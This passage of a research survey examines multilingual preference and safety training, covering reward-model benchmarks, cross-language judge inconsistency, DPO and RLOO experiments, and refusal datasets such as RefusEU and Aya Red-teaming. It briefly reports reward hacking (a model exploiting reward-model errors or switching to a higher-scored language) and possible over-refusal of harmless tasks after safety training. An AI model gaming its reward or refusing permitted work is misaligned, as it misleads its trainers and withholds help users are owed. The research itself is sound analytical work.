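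Bold text may not itself sway voters, since a clearly organized answer may also be a better one. Testing this would require showing people the same content with and without the formatting. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better guide to ability. A model trained on these votes may learn to format its French answers heavily whether or not that helps anyone.

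These collections mostly leave out safety by design. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe prompts and answers. Watts and colleagues used a model instead of the Karya workers for their toxicity test because they did not think it ethical to show the workers such text. Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote their ready-made prompts to avoid hate speech, politics, misinformation and physical health. IndoPref includes safety prompts, but it has only 522 prompts in total, spread across ten domains.

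Adding harmful requests to a voting site would not solve this problem. Someone who asks for a letter threatening a landlord will probably prefer the model that writes it, so the vote would count against the refusal. The landlord, who is best placed to object, never sees the two answers. Collecting safety data therefore requires people who judge an answer by what it could do to others, including native speakers who write harmful test requests.

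## How accurately reward models and model judges rate answers outside English

Most languages have few or no human comparisons, so developers usually use a model to pick the better of two answers. John Dang and colleagues, for example, used a reward model from Cohere to train an Aya model in many languages. A reward model outputs a number for each answer, while a model judge outputs a written verdict. Both are fast and cheap, but developers who train on a model's choices also train on its mistakes, and they often can't read the language well enough to notice them.

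### How M-RewardBench works

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of reward models across many languages. They started from RewardBench, an English test in which each prompt comes with two answers and people have confirmed which one is better. They translated the prompts and answers into 23 languages with Google Translate, then discarded items with several translation errors and items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". This left 2,869 items per language: 1,430 on reasoning (code and mathematics), 736 on safety and 703 chats.

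A model is correct on a pair of answers if it scores the better one higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The better answer is the one preferred in English. If Indonesian readers would prefer the other answer, scoring that one higher still counts as an error.

Gureja and colleagues checked how often the English labels hold in other languages by asking native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer themselves. At first the speakers agreed with the English labels on 80% to 87% of items. Most disagreements were on safety items, where the speakers had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after filtering and after discussions with the annotators in which some labels changed. The later figures probably overstate independent agreement, but the labels seem good enough to identify a weak reward model.

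The test also has 400 items each for Chinese and German in which the model must pick the better of two translations that people had scored. GPT-4o picked the better German translation in 95% of easy pairs but only 61% of pairs with similar scores. This suggests it was poor at judging finer differences in wording.

### The 2024 scores and the effect of translation

GPT-4 Turbo did best in 2024, averaging 83.5% over the 23 languages, while the weakest model averaged 53.3%. Model judges scored 3% lower on average than in English. Reward models dropped by more than 8%, as did DPO-trained models whose probabilities served as scores. For the ten best models, the drop was about 2 points in reasoning and around 6 points in the other categories. One reward model, URM Llama 3.1 8B, lost 21 points on ordinary chats but only 3 on safety.

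Some models' accuracy also varied greatly between languages. The reward model Tülu 2.5 13B scored 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, while GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language tested.

Translation errors in the test may account for part of the loss, since a mistranslation can remove the fault that made one answer worse. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google's translations with those of NLLB, which they consider worse, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Judges lost only about 3% in the first place, so imperfect translation could explain a good part of their gap. The study did not test human translations, so how much of the gap would remain with them is unknown from its results.

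### Newer models on translated and native tests

These scores are now out of date. In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on examples in 72 languages and compared them with other open models. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right. MM-Eval is another multilingual test, and IndoPref is the Indonesian dataset with native prompts.

| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench (23 languages) | MM-Eval (18 languages) | IndoPref (Indonesian) |
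|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |
| Nemotron Multilingual 49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| mR3 14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |

The gap between English and the translated test has shrunk to less than two points for all five models. Most of this progress seems to come from better general-purpose models. mR3 was built on Qwen3-14B, and its multilingual training added less than one point on each of M-RewardBench and IndoPref. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two other models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also beat the 2024 scores.

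All five models scored much lower on IndoPref, by 15 points or more. Translated tests may overstate accuracy, but IndoPref's pairs may also be harder. All its answers come from competent models, so the two answers in a pair may be closer in quality. An English test with equally close pairs would help separate these explanations. M-Prometheus scored below chance, possibly because of a technical failure, since its smaller version got 60.1%. Safety is a weak spot on the native prompts too. The 12 models that Wiyono and colleagues tested judged only 58% to 71% of safety pairs correctly.

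M-RewardBench doesn't test cultural preferences. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduced a separate test that covers ten cultures. Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges on their ratings of how native an answer seems. The judges improved substantially but still sometimes disagreed with people.

A more accurate reward model also doesn't guarantee a better-trained model. Anugraha and colleagues used mR3 14B and Nemotron separately to label answers for DPO. Nemotron was less accurate on every test in the table, yet the model trained on its labels won slightly more multilingual chat comparisons (47.0% against 45.2%). The model trained on mR3's labels did better on knowledge and mathematics.

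### The claim that accuracy is at chance in low-resource languages

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) are far more pessimistic in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*. Drawing on a review of 207 studies, their position paper puts the accuracy of reward models in low-resource languages at 49% to 50%. They conclude that safety training after pretraining is structurally ineffective in these languages.

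They cite two sources for the figure, but it comes from a single experiment in *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024). One of the cited sources, M-RewardBench, can't support the claim because it classes all its languages as high- or mid-resource. For the experiment, Shen and colleagues machine-translated HH-RLHF, an English preference dataset about helpfulness and harm, with a small version of NLLB. They then trained a reward model on the combined data, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

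| Languages | Reward model | With an added training method |
|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian, Urdu | 49.4% | 49.9% |

The range of "49% to 50%" therefore describes two versions of one small reward model, averaged over five languages. Shen and colleagues plausibly blame the lack of pretraining text in these languages, but the translation may also be a cause. If NLLB turned both answers into equally garbled Kamba, no reward model could have told them apart. The model also scored only 63% in the high-resource languages, so it is a poor guide to what a good reward model can do.

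Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure needs independent replication in more languages. Elsewhere they write that it holds regardless of model scale, but Shen and colleagues tested only one size. Their own evidence comes from 20 safety classifiers, which averaged 82.8% on standard American English and 67.1% across 50 other English dialects. Training on dialect data almost closed the overall gap, although the classifiers still missed more harmful text in six of the dialects. This fits Lucas and colleagues' view that some of the damage is hard to repair, but it also shows that later training can repair most of it, at least within English.

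Shen and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that translating English preferences into Kamba and training a small model on them can fail completely. It doesn't show how well today's larger models judge answers in Hausa or Urdu, and neither M-RewardBench nor IndoPref includes any of the five languages. Accuracy in low-resource languages may well be much lower than in French or Hindi, but 50% is not a sound general estimate.

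### What wrong labels teach a reward model

If a labeller really is at chance, more labels don't help. Suppose a tenant's letter to a landlord exists in two Swahili versions, and every Swahili speaker prefers the first. A judge labels many such pairs and is right with probability $p$. Let $d$ be the difference between the two rewards. The average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$L(d) = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

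It is smallest where $\sigma(d) = p$, so the reward model learns the log-odds

$$d = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Labels that are right | Learned log-odds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 75% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0 |

If labels were always right, $d$ would keep growing. Random errors make the learned preference weaker than the real one, but the reward model still scores the better letter higher as long as $p$ is above 50%. Developers can also reduce these errors by taking the majority vote of several judges. If eleven judges are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If each is right only 50% of the time, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge, and the reward model learns nothing about which letter is better.

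Systematic errors are worse because they teach the reward model something false. Suppose the better letter is also the longer one in three quarters of pairs, and compare a judge that errs at random with one that favours length. Both are right 75% of the time overall:

| Pairs | Random errors | Judge that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| Better letter is longer (75% of pairs) | 75% right, log-odds 1.1 | 90% right, log-odds 2.2 |
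| Better letter is shorter (25% of pairs) | 75% right, log-odds 1.1 | 30% right, log-odds −0.8 |

If quality adds $a$ to the reward and length adds $b$, the second judge's labels give $a + b = 2.2$ and $a - b = -0.8$, so $a$ is about 0.7 and $b$ about 1.5. The reward model learns to weight length about twice as heavily as quality, and a language model trained against it will write longer letters. More labels from this judge make the estimates of these weights more precise but don't correct them. Labels from other judges help only if those judges don't share the preference for longer letters.

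A judge might pick up a preference for English-like wording from translated training text, and this preference would work the same way. An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether errors come from such a preference or are random.

### The same answer judged in different languages

One way to look for language-dependent errors is to show a judge the same answer in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five judges, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, on five tasks in 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

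$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, but the values they list average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it.

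These low kappa values can make the judges look less consistent than they were, because Fu and Liu showed them only correct reference answers. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers on one reading test, so its verdicts in two languages would agree 95.5% of the time by chance, and its kappa of 0.14 corresponds to actual agreement of about 96%. The result for mathematics is more worrying. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24, so its verdicts in two languages differed about one time in five.

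GPT-4o was somewhat more consistent when asked for an explanation along with its verdict. A newer method, from *When Languages Disagree* (2026), uses a judge's conflicting verdicts across languages to improve the judge. It raised both consistency and accuracy on most tests, whereas a simple vote across languages was unreliable and sometimes did worse than the original judge.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found that some of the inconsistency systematically favors certain languages. They had four judges and four reward models score the M-RewardBench answers one at a time, in English and 22 other languages. Hindi and Hebrew answers tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian answers the lowest. The judges' scores differed between languages by up to half a point on a five-point scale. The reward models tended to give higher scores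 to languages with less web text (a rank correlation of −0.81). Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like. Uncertainty did predict higher scores across languages, but within a single language, chat answers that were less predictable to a model mostly got lower scores. Translation may also contribute. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators translated the test, but Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate, which could have made some of the faults in bad answers harder to detect.

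If a reward model adds two points to every Hindi answer, it still ranks Hindi answers in the same order, so accuracy on pairs doesn't reveal the problem. But a safety filter that applies one cut-off to all languages will accept more Hindi answers. With a single cut-off, a Skywork reward model accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones on safety prompts, although it ranked pairs well in both languages (93% and 87% correct). Correcting the scores separately for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 61% on average. During reinforcement learning, a model might also earn extra reward by switching to a language that gets higher scores.

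Researchers often don't check model judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language. Eight papers had no check, and three of those eight judged answers in low-resource languages. One team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English.

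## Preference training experiments across languages

Okapi, one of the translated datasets of 2023, was also an early attempt at preference training outside English. For each of 26 languages, Okapi translated prompts, had the model being trained answer them, translated the answers back into English and asked ChatGPT to rank them. Because ChatGPT saw only the English translations, it could rank a clumsy Vietnamese answer highly if the translation read well. Multilingual models without preference training later outperformed the Okapi models, which could have meant that preference training doesn't work well across languages, or only that Okapi's data were poor.

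Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, suspected the data. They ran the experiment that most later work starts from.

### Fifty thousand prompts, two answers each

Dang and colleagues started with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that had instruction tuning in 23 languages but no preference training. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and translated them into the other 22 languages with NLLB. They then paired answers from two Cohere models. Command, which is proficient mainly in English, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated its answers. Command R+, which was trained for multilingual use, answered directly in each language. A Cohere reward model chose the preferred answer in each pair.

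The researchers made four mixtures from this material:

| Mixture | Prompts per language | Total |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| All 23 languages, same budget | about 2,200 | 50,000 |
| All 23 languages, larger budget | 10,000 | 230,000 |

The first three have the same total amount of data, so differences between them should come from the number of languages.

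### DPO and RLOO

Dang and colleagues trained on each mixture with two methods. DPO learns from the fixed pairs, both of whose answers came from other models. RLOO, short for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", is an online method, which means that the model writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them on the spot. For each prompt $x$ the model writes $k$ answers, and each answer $y_i$ earns the credit

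$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other $k-1$ answers. Training makes an answer more probable if its credit is positive and less probable if it is negative. A separate penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Dang and colleagues used $k = 2$, so each answer competes with just one other. If two Turkish letters score 1.8 and 0.6, their credits are +1.2 and −1.2.

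In RLOO, as in DPO, only the difference between answers to the same prompt matters, so a reward model that scores all Hindi answers too high by the same amount does no harm if both answers are in Hindi. RLOO needs only the prompts from each mixture, so it did not use Command's translated answers directly.

### Wins, losses and ties

GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language from the Aya Evaluation Suite. These are the averages over 23 languages:

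| Mixture | DPO: wins | DPO: losses | RLOO: wins | RLOO: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.3% | 40.6% | 46.4% | 38.9% |
| Five languages | 43.8% | 39.1% | 54.4% | 35.8% |
| 23 languages, same budget | 47.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| 23 languages, larger budget | 50.2% | 39.0% | 53.4% | 37.0% |

The judge could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean training made the model worse. DPO on English alone won 43.3% of comparisons and lost 40.6%, a small improvement.

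Ties also affect the best-known result, in which RLOO had a win rate of 54.4% and DPO 43.8%, both on the five-language mixture. DPO tied 17% of its comparisons there and RLOO only 10%, and their loss rates differ by just 3.3 points. If a tie counts as half a win, the gap shrinks from 10.6 points to 7. RLOO still did better on every mixture. DPO's best win rate was 50.2%, with the larger budget.

DPO kept improving as languages and data were added, whereas RLOO got most of its benefit from the first five languages. On a second task, summarizing news articles, RLOO's win rate did keep rising, from 65.1% with five languages to 70.7% with 23. But on the largest mixture, its answers deteriorated after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had started to exploit errors in the reward model, since more languages and prompts create more opportunities to do so.

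They also report that multilingual training helps English, with RLOO's English win rate rising from 47.5% when trained on English data alone to 53.0% with 23 languages. Each figure is based on only 200 English prompts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. The averages over all languages are more reliable, although each comes from a single training run.

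### Transfer to languages outside the preference data

After preference training on English alone, RLOO won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. After training on five languages, it won 54.9% in the remaining 18 and lost 35.5%. DPO's win rate barely rose with the extra languages, from 42.9% to 43.3%.

The two RLOO averages cover different languages, but that difference can't explain the gap between them. The English-only model could have averaged 54.9% on the same 18 languages only if its win rate in the other four were about 8%.

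The averages also imply a win rate of about 53% in the five training languages, slightly lower than in the languages left out. Little of what the model learned seems to have been specific to training languages such as German or Turkish. However, Aya 23 already had pretraining and instruction data in all 23 languages, including those left out of the preference data, so the experiment can't show whether a language the model doesn't support, such as Yoruba, would benefit.

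*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trains models to reason in one of eleven languages at a time, using GRPO, a relative of RLOO that compares each answer with a larger group. Much of the improvement carried over to other languages, and English was often not the best source. For two Qwen3 models, Chinese improved more from training in Bengali than in any other foreign language. But Swahili and Telugu gained less from other languages and more from their own data. The pattern may differ for chat, since these experiments tested reasoning and not how well answers please users.

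### Better answers or less translationese

The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. In every language but English, DPO could therefore satisfy most pairs by making text that reads like a translation less probable. Dang and colleagues intended to steer the model away from translationese in this way. This improves the text for users, but an answer can sound less translated without having more useful content. The 91% may also partly reflect the difference between the two models, since the translated answers came from Command and the others from Command R+. Translating Command R+'s own English answers would have separated the two effects.

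Translationese can't fully explain the gains. Training on the English-only pairs, which contained no translations, still helped a little in other languages. RLOO produced the largest gains and did not train the model on Command's translations, although the reward model may have penalized translationese in Aya 23's own answers.

The evaluation has a related weakness. NLLB translated the test prompts as well as the training prompts, and professional editors corrected the test prompts in only five of the languages. No person compared the answers. Dang and colleagues report that their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87% of pairs, but if both had rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, they would have agreed on about 84% of pairs by chance. In English, where no answer was a translation, they agreed on 88% of pairs, which is more reassuring.

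Length may also have helped DPO. Its best summarization model wrote 234 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, compared with 138 for the original model and 171 for RLOO. The experiment is good evidence that preference training raises a strong model judge's ratings of answers in many languages at once, but weaker evidence that speakers of those languages would notice an improvement.

### Whose answers the model learns from

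RLOO's advantage could come from scoring answers during training or from using the model's own answers. *CroCo* helps separate the two explanations. It has a model write 64 answers to each prompt, in English and six other European languages, and scores them with a reward model trained only on English preferences. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. The rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average, which is poor but usually not the worst. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on these fixed pairs.

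After training with this method, EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, won 54% to 58% of comparisons against its original version in each of the seven languages. When the pairs came from the smaller Tiny Aya instead, the gains on standard tests mostly shrank or disappeared. Scoring new answers during training brought no further benefit in Danish, the only language compared. Much of RLOO's advantage in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from training on the model's own answers.

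The win rates depend on the judge. The figures above come from a Qwen judge, and the reward model was also built on Qwen, so the two may have similar biases. A judge from another developer, Mistral, gave smaller margins and rated the trained Tiny Aya slightly below the original in Danish and English.

DPO also did less damage than instruction tuning on translated data. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data, EuroLLM's test scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points after DPO but fell by 5 to 8 points after instruction tuning. According to *CroCo*, translation noise affects both answers in a pair, so the difference between them remains informative, whereas instruction tuning trains the model to copy the noise.

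### CM-Align: the most typical English answer as a reference

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds preference pairs without a reward model. A model answers each prompt 30 times in English and 30 times in each of four other languages. The English answer that agrees best with the other 29 becomes the reference. In mathematics, this is decided by a majority vote on the final number. For general requests, a second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the reference is the answer whose embedding is most similar to the others. In every other language, the answer closest to the English reference is marked as preferred and the one furthest from it as rejected. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO and an extra term that makes the preferred answers more probable.

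The table shows scores before and after training on English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo in those five languages plus Bengali and German.

| Model | Mathematics, training languages | Mathematics, five other languages | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 → 70.2 | 53.3 → 60.0 | 33.6 → 42.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.3 → 73.7 | 42.8 → 47.8 | 26.2 → 40.4 |
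| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 → 67.3 | 50.9 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 55.3 |

The languages left out of preference training gained about as much as the training languages, or more. In Swahili mathematics, Llama 3.2 improved from 51.2 to 61.2, but Qwen, which could hardly do any beforehand, improved only from 3.2 to 8.0. Preference training apparently brings out abilities a model already has but can't add ones it didn't learn in pretraining.

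For Llama 3.2, choosing the English reference solution by majority vote rather than at random raised the share of correct references from 81% to 91% and the final mathematics average by 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LIDR, an earlier method that has a model translate its own English answers and treats the translations as better than the answers it wrote directly. In Dang and colleagues' data, the direct answers usually won. With LIDR, Llama 3.2's win rate on general requests rose from 64% to 73% in English but fell from 28% to 7% in Spanish. Qwen improved greatly in Chinese but got much worse in Spanish, French and Russian. Training a small model to prefer its own translations is evidently risky.

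### CAPO: human corrections as preferences

In the CAPO pairs, a human correction of a machine translation wins over the original. Every prompt asks for a translation from English. Pokharel and colleagues used 100 such pairs for each of eight languages and trained Llama 3.1 8B with a modified loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

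Unlike DPO, this loss has no reference model. Its second term is meant to strengthen the signal from clear preferences and weaken it for doubtful ones. Pokharel and colleagues describe the ratio in this term as growing when the model clearly favors the winner, but as printed it shrinks, because log-probabilities are negative. For example, if the winner has a log-probability of −40 and the loser −50, the ratio is 0.8. If training raises the winner to −30 with the loser unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.6. With their settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the first term rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the second falls from 1.6 to 1.2, which cancels part of the first term's gain.

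The ratio also lowers the loss from the start. If both answers are equally probable, the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 without the extra term. The low training loss that Pokharel and colleagues report therefore doesn't show that the model learned more.

On a test of two-turn conversations, GPT-4 Turbo scored the original model 7.03 out of 10 on average, the DPO version 7.09 and the CAPO version 7.40. CAPO's average gain over the original was almost the same in the four tested languages that appeared in training (0.39) as in French, Spanish and Japanese, which did not (0.36). The German score fell, even though German was in the training data.

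It would be surprising if training on corrected translations made a model better at conversation in Japanese. The test had 80 prompts per language and training used only 50 small updates, so the result needs repeating with several random seeds before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, the method would be attractive because translation companies routinely produce such corrections.

### Cross-lingual ranking optimization

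A model asked a question in Korean sometimes answers in English, and even an excellent English answer is of little use to someone who reads only Korean. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses language and quality together by ranking four answers to each prompt: a good Korean answer first, then a good English one, a poor Korean one and a poor English one.

The data came from 3,000 English preference pairs, which GPT-5 translated into each target language. The main part of the loss is

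$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \text{ above } j} \Delta_{ij}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_i) - \beta\, h(y_j)\big)\Big]$$

where $h$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. Four answers make six pairs, so this is the DPO loss summed over six comparisons with different weights. Each weight $\Delta_{ij}$ depends on the answers' positions and on values that Lee and colleagues assigned to the four ranks: 9, 7, 5 and 4. The two Korean answers differ by 4 and the two good answers by only 2, so quality generally counts for more than language. A further term directly raises the probability of the good Korean answer.

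The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the same model after instruction tuning alone, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, ranking | Llama 2 7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% | 63.8% |
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% | 37.5% |

In Swahili and Bengali, Llama 3 performed worse after DPO on translated preference pairs than after instruction tuning alone. Ranking avoided this drop for Llama 3 but not for the older Llama 2. As with Qwen on Swahili mathematics, the method probably needs a model that is already reasonably good at the language.

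Some of the Swahili gain may come simply from answering in Swahili, because the judge penalized answers in the wrong language. When Lee and colleagues ranked a poor answer in the target language above a good English one, the Swahili win rate rose further, to 67.4%, while Chinese, Indonesian and Korean did slightly worse.

### When the right answer depends on the place

These methods rely on English to different degrees:

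| Method | What decides the winner | What comes from English |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | A reward model's score | Prompts |
| *CroCo* | A reward model's score | Prompts and the reward model's preferences |
| CM-Align | Similarity to an English answer | Prompts and the standard for a good answer |
| CAPO | A human correction | Content, but not wording |
| Ranking optimization | Which answer won in English | Prompts, answers and preferences |

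CM-Align and ranking optimization both assume that the better answer in English is also the better answer in other languages. This is harmless in mathematics, where the correct number is the same in every language, but it can fail even for a short factual question. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the emergency number without naming a country. Most English answers would probably give 911, so CM-Align would take 911 as its reference, and a German answer with that number could rank above one with 112. A majority vote removes random mistakes in English, but it also selects the most conventional answer.

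Han and colleagues measured this drawback for related methods. One method, CLO, is a variant of DPO that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline. It teaches a model to prefer a Korean answer to its English counterpart when the question is in Korean, and the reverse for English questions. Han and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on about 6,000 English conversations and their translations into six languages. They tested it on general knowledge and on everyday local questions. They removed the country's name from the local questions so that only the language indicated which country was meant.

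Training with CLO raised accuracy by 1.9 points on general knowledge and lowered it by 3.4 points on the local questions. Plain instruction tuning on the same translated data gained 0.9 points on general knowledge but lost the least on local questions. CLO penalizes English replies to Korean questions, so a preference for the English language can't explain the 3.4-point drop. However, the model became more likely to choose answers associated with Britain or the United States.

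The local test simplifies by treating Spain as the right setting for every question in Spanish. A model that stops assuming this loses points, although it might serve a user in Mexico better. Han and colleagues also recovered some of the lost ability by adjusting the model's internal activations to favor local context. Accuracy on local questions rose again, but did not fully recover in the models with the strongest cross-lingual training.

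Nobody has yet measured the same cost for CM-Align, CAPO or ranking optimization. CM-Align improved on general requests that people had adapted to each language, so any cost for ordinary requests may be small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss cultural context. Until this cost is measured, it seems sensible to use English answers as a reference for mathematics and code, and to ask native speakers about matters such as food, manners or tenancy law. For example, a Turkish letter about a leaking tap could closely match the English reference but cite a right that tenants in Turkey don't have.

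## Safety training experiments across languages

Refusal of harmful requests should transfer between languages more easily than advice on local matters such as tenancy law, because helping someone plan a robbery is as wrong in Turkish as in English. Several research teams have tested this by varying the languages or kinds of harm in the safety data and measuring how the trained model behaves.

### How RefusEU's makers produced refusal pairs

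*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset with more than 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair has a harmful request, a refusal as the preferred answer, and a rejected answer that was meant to comply. Models wrote the requests directly in each language, following a list of 14 categories of harm and ten writing styles. The instructions for writing the requests were translated from Polish.

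Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals. The harmful answers came from a version of the same model whose safety training had been removed by a third party. Two safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or harmful, then filtered the requests and both sets of answers.

One researcher checked 100 pairs per language, reading them in machine translation. All 1,200 refusals were genuine and safe, but the rejected answers were less consistent. The researcher judged 96 of them dangerous in Polish but only 57 in German. Many German pairs therefore train a model to prefer a refusal to an answer that was not clearly harmful.

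### English-only and multilingual refusal training

Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They started from versions without working safety training, so that any refusals would come from the new data. The table shows harmful response rates, the share of harmful test requests that a model answered. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the low-resource ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

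| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough and that data in all 12 languages worked best for both the 8B and 70B models, but their figures support this only for the 70B model. After English-only training, the 70B model still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. The 8B model answered an average of 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages, which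 used twelve times as much data. Even in the 70B model, English-only training cut the average from 68% to 5%.

The experiment may overstate how well refusal carries over to other languages. Both models had already learned to refuse, so the new training may have partly restored an old behaviour, which is probably easier than teaching it for the first time. The test requests also came from the same process as the training requests. All six "low-resource" languages are official languages of the European Union, with far more digital text than Hausa or Igbo.

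Separate runs also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. In 7 of the 11 languages other than English, training on English pairs reduced harmful answers more than training on pairs in the language itself. The model answered 8.1% of harmful Latvian requests after training on Latvian and 6.2% after training on English. Training on Latvian also carried over poorly to English, where the model still answered 35% of harmful requests. A model that knows little Latvian may learn less from Latvian examples, though each figure comes from a single run.

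Many of the smaller model's refusals were in the wrong language. English-only training cut the share of harmful Slovak requests it answered in Slovak from 74% to 23%. With training on all 12 languages, the share of French requests answered in French still fell from 98% to 22%. The problem was rare in the 70B model. A wrong-language reply matters most when someone has asked about suicide and can't read the English response.

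### What refusal training did to other abilities

Scores on Global-MMLU, a mostly translated exam, hardly changed after training on all 12 languages. The 8B model's score fell from 52.4 to 52.0, and the 70B model's fell from 73.0 to 72.7.

The quality of the models' free writing fell more than their exam scores. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 ordinary tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and a model judge scored the results from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 70B model's average score for doing the task correctly fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages, a drop that the exam alone would not have revealed.

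Some of the loss could come from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. RefusEU contains only harmful requests, so it has no examples of requests a model should help with. A model that declined to rephrase a sentence would score badly on correctness. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not test whether the models refused harmless requests, so part of the drop in harmful answers may come from models that refuse too readily.

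### Global and local harm in Aya Red-teaming

RefusEU uses the same list of harms for every language, so it is unlikely to include an insult that only people in one region would recognize. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers to write prompts that include such cases. Their Aya Red-teaming dataset contains 7,419 harmful prompts in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Serbian and Filipino. The speakers labeled about 34% of the prompts as local harm, which people recognize only if they know a particular culture or its history, and the rest as global harm, which people recognize almost everywhere.

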